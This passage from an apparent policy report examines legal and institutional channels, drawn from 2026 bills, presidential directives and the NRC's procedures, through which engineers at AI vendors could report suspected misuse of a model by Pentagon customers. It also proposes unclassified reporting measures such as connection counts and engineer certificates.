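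President Obama tried to fill part of this gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids officials from taking away a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, and lets people who have lost an appeal inside their agency ask for a review by three inspectors general. Congress passed a similar ban in 2014. But the inspectors general can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. An engineer can also keep a clearance and still lose access to one office.

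### The bills in Congress

Congress came close to closing some of these gaps in 2026. On 21 May the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would make three changes to section 4701 that matter to a vendor engineer:

- It would remove the exclusion for intelligence agencies.
- It would protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to the contract. An engineer could then decline to repair a connection for a search that was clearly illegal.
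- It would bar officials from asking a contractor to carry out a reprisal, which would end the exception for direct orders.

The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. It contains the second and third changes but keeps the intelligence exclusion (Congressional Record, 2026). On 30 November the Senate's version was on the House's schedule, according to Newsroom America, but the House postponed it after a member objected that too few members were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January.

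Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who work on AI if they warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors.

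Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because it covers serious dangers to public safety or national security even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Ohio search would fall far below that threshold. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which workers the law covers.

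Grassley's bill would do more for an engineer who discovered that a model was dangerous than for one who saw an analyst misuse a model that worked well. A law that protects reports to an employer also does not clear the employer to receive classified information.

### How nuclear workers report problems

Nuclear plant workers have an easier choice, because most of what they see is not secret. A worker can call the NRC or visit the resident inspector's office and describe a problem in full. A panel of NRC staff decides how to handle the report, which the agency calls an allegation, and the agency normally writes to the worker afterwards to explain what it found. It tries to keep the worker's name confidential but can't guarantee it. The main weakness is that the NRC may refer the problem to the plant's owner, as it did with the letter about sleeping guards at Peach Bottom.

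A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids plant owners and their contractors to punish workers for reporting safety problems to the agency or their employer. It also protects workers who refuse to do something illegal after pointing out that it is illegal. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can also fine the owner or suspend its licence. An AI company has no such power over the Pentagon, so it could not protect its engineer this way.

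The regulation also bars employers from using confidentiality agreements to keep workers from going to the NRC. George Galatis could therefore report the Millstone fuel problem to the NRC without anyone's permission, although it took him years to get results.

An NRC employee who disagrees with one of the agency's decisions can also file a written "differing professional opinion." Managers then appoint a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel studies the dispute, a senior manager decides it, and the employee can appeal.

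An AI company could copy this procedure more easily than the NRC's legal powers. Suppose a cleared manager hears about the Ohio search and decides that it is acceptable. The engineer could ask for a second opinion from a panel of three other cleared employees, at least one of whom has no part in selling to the Pentagon. The contract would have to give the panel access to the details. The panel would protect against a manager who did not want to upset the customer, but it could not make the customer answer its questions.

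### Reports that reveal no secrets

A company could also agree with the Pentagon on a few useful reports that describe no classified work, so that uncleared executives could read them. The two sides would have to settle the wording in advance and record in the contract's classification guidance that the reports are unclassified. An engineer who instead invented a private code for "something is wrong here" would probably be breaking the secrecy agreement.

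| Report | What headquarters would learn | What it would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections between the model and bulk location databases, and number of legal approvals on file | Whether any connection lacks an approval | Whether the approvals are sound, or how analysts use an approved connection |
| A quarterly certificate in which each engineer answers yes or no to "Have you seen a use that may break the terms?" | Whether someone on site is worried | What the engineer saw, or what happened in offices the engineer can't enter |
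| Number of times monitors asked for access and the customer refused | How much of the customer's use may be out of view | Whether the refusals had innocent reasons |
| Notice that an engineer has made a report to an inspector general | That a cleared investigator has been told of a concern | The subject or the outcome |

The counts of database connections and approvals would be the most informative. If a customer reported twelve connections and nine approvals, an executive with no clearance could ask about the other three. The Pentagon might object that even the number of databases is sensitive. It could then report only whether the two numbers match.

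A certificate works best when every engineer has to complete it on a fixed date. Engineers then don't have to decide whether a worry is serious enough to justify a formal complaint, and a missing certificate is a reason to ask questions. The engineer in the Ohio case could answer "yes" without mentioning phones, addresses or analysts. Headquarters could respond by sending a cleared lawyer to the site or asking the Pentagon to show a cleared manager the approval.

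But a certificate can also expose the engineer. If an office has only one engineer, the customer will know who answered "yes". The company could combine the answers and tell its executives that, for example, two of its thirty engineers had a concern. A cleared manager could keep the individual certificates on the classified network and use them to see which offices the concerns came from.
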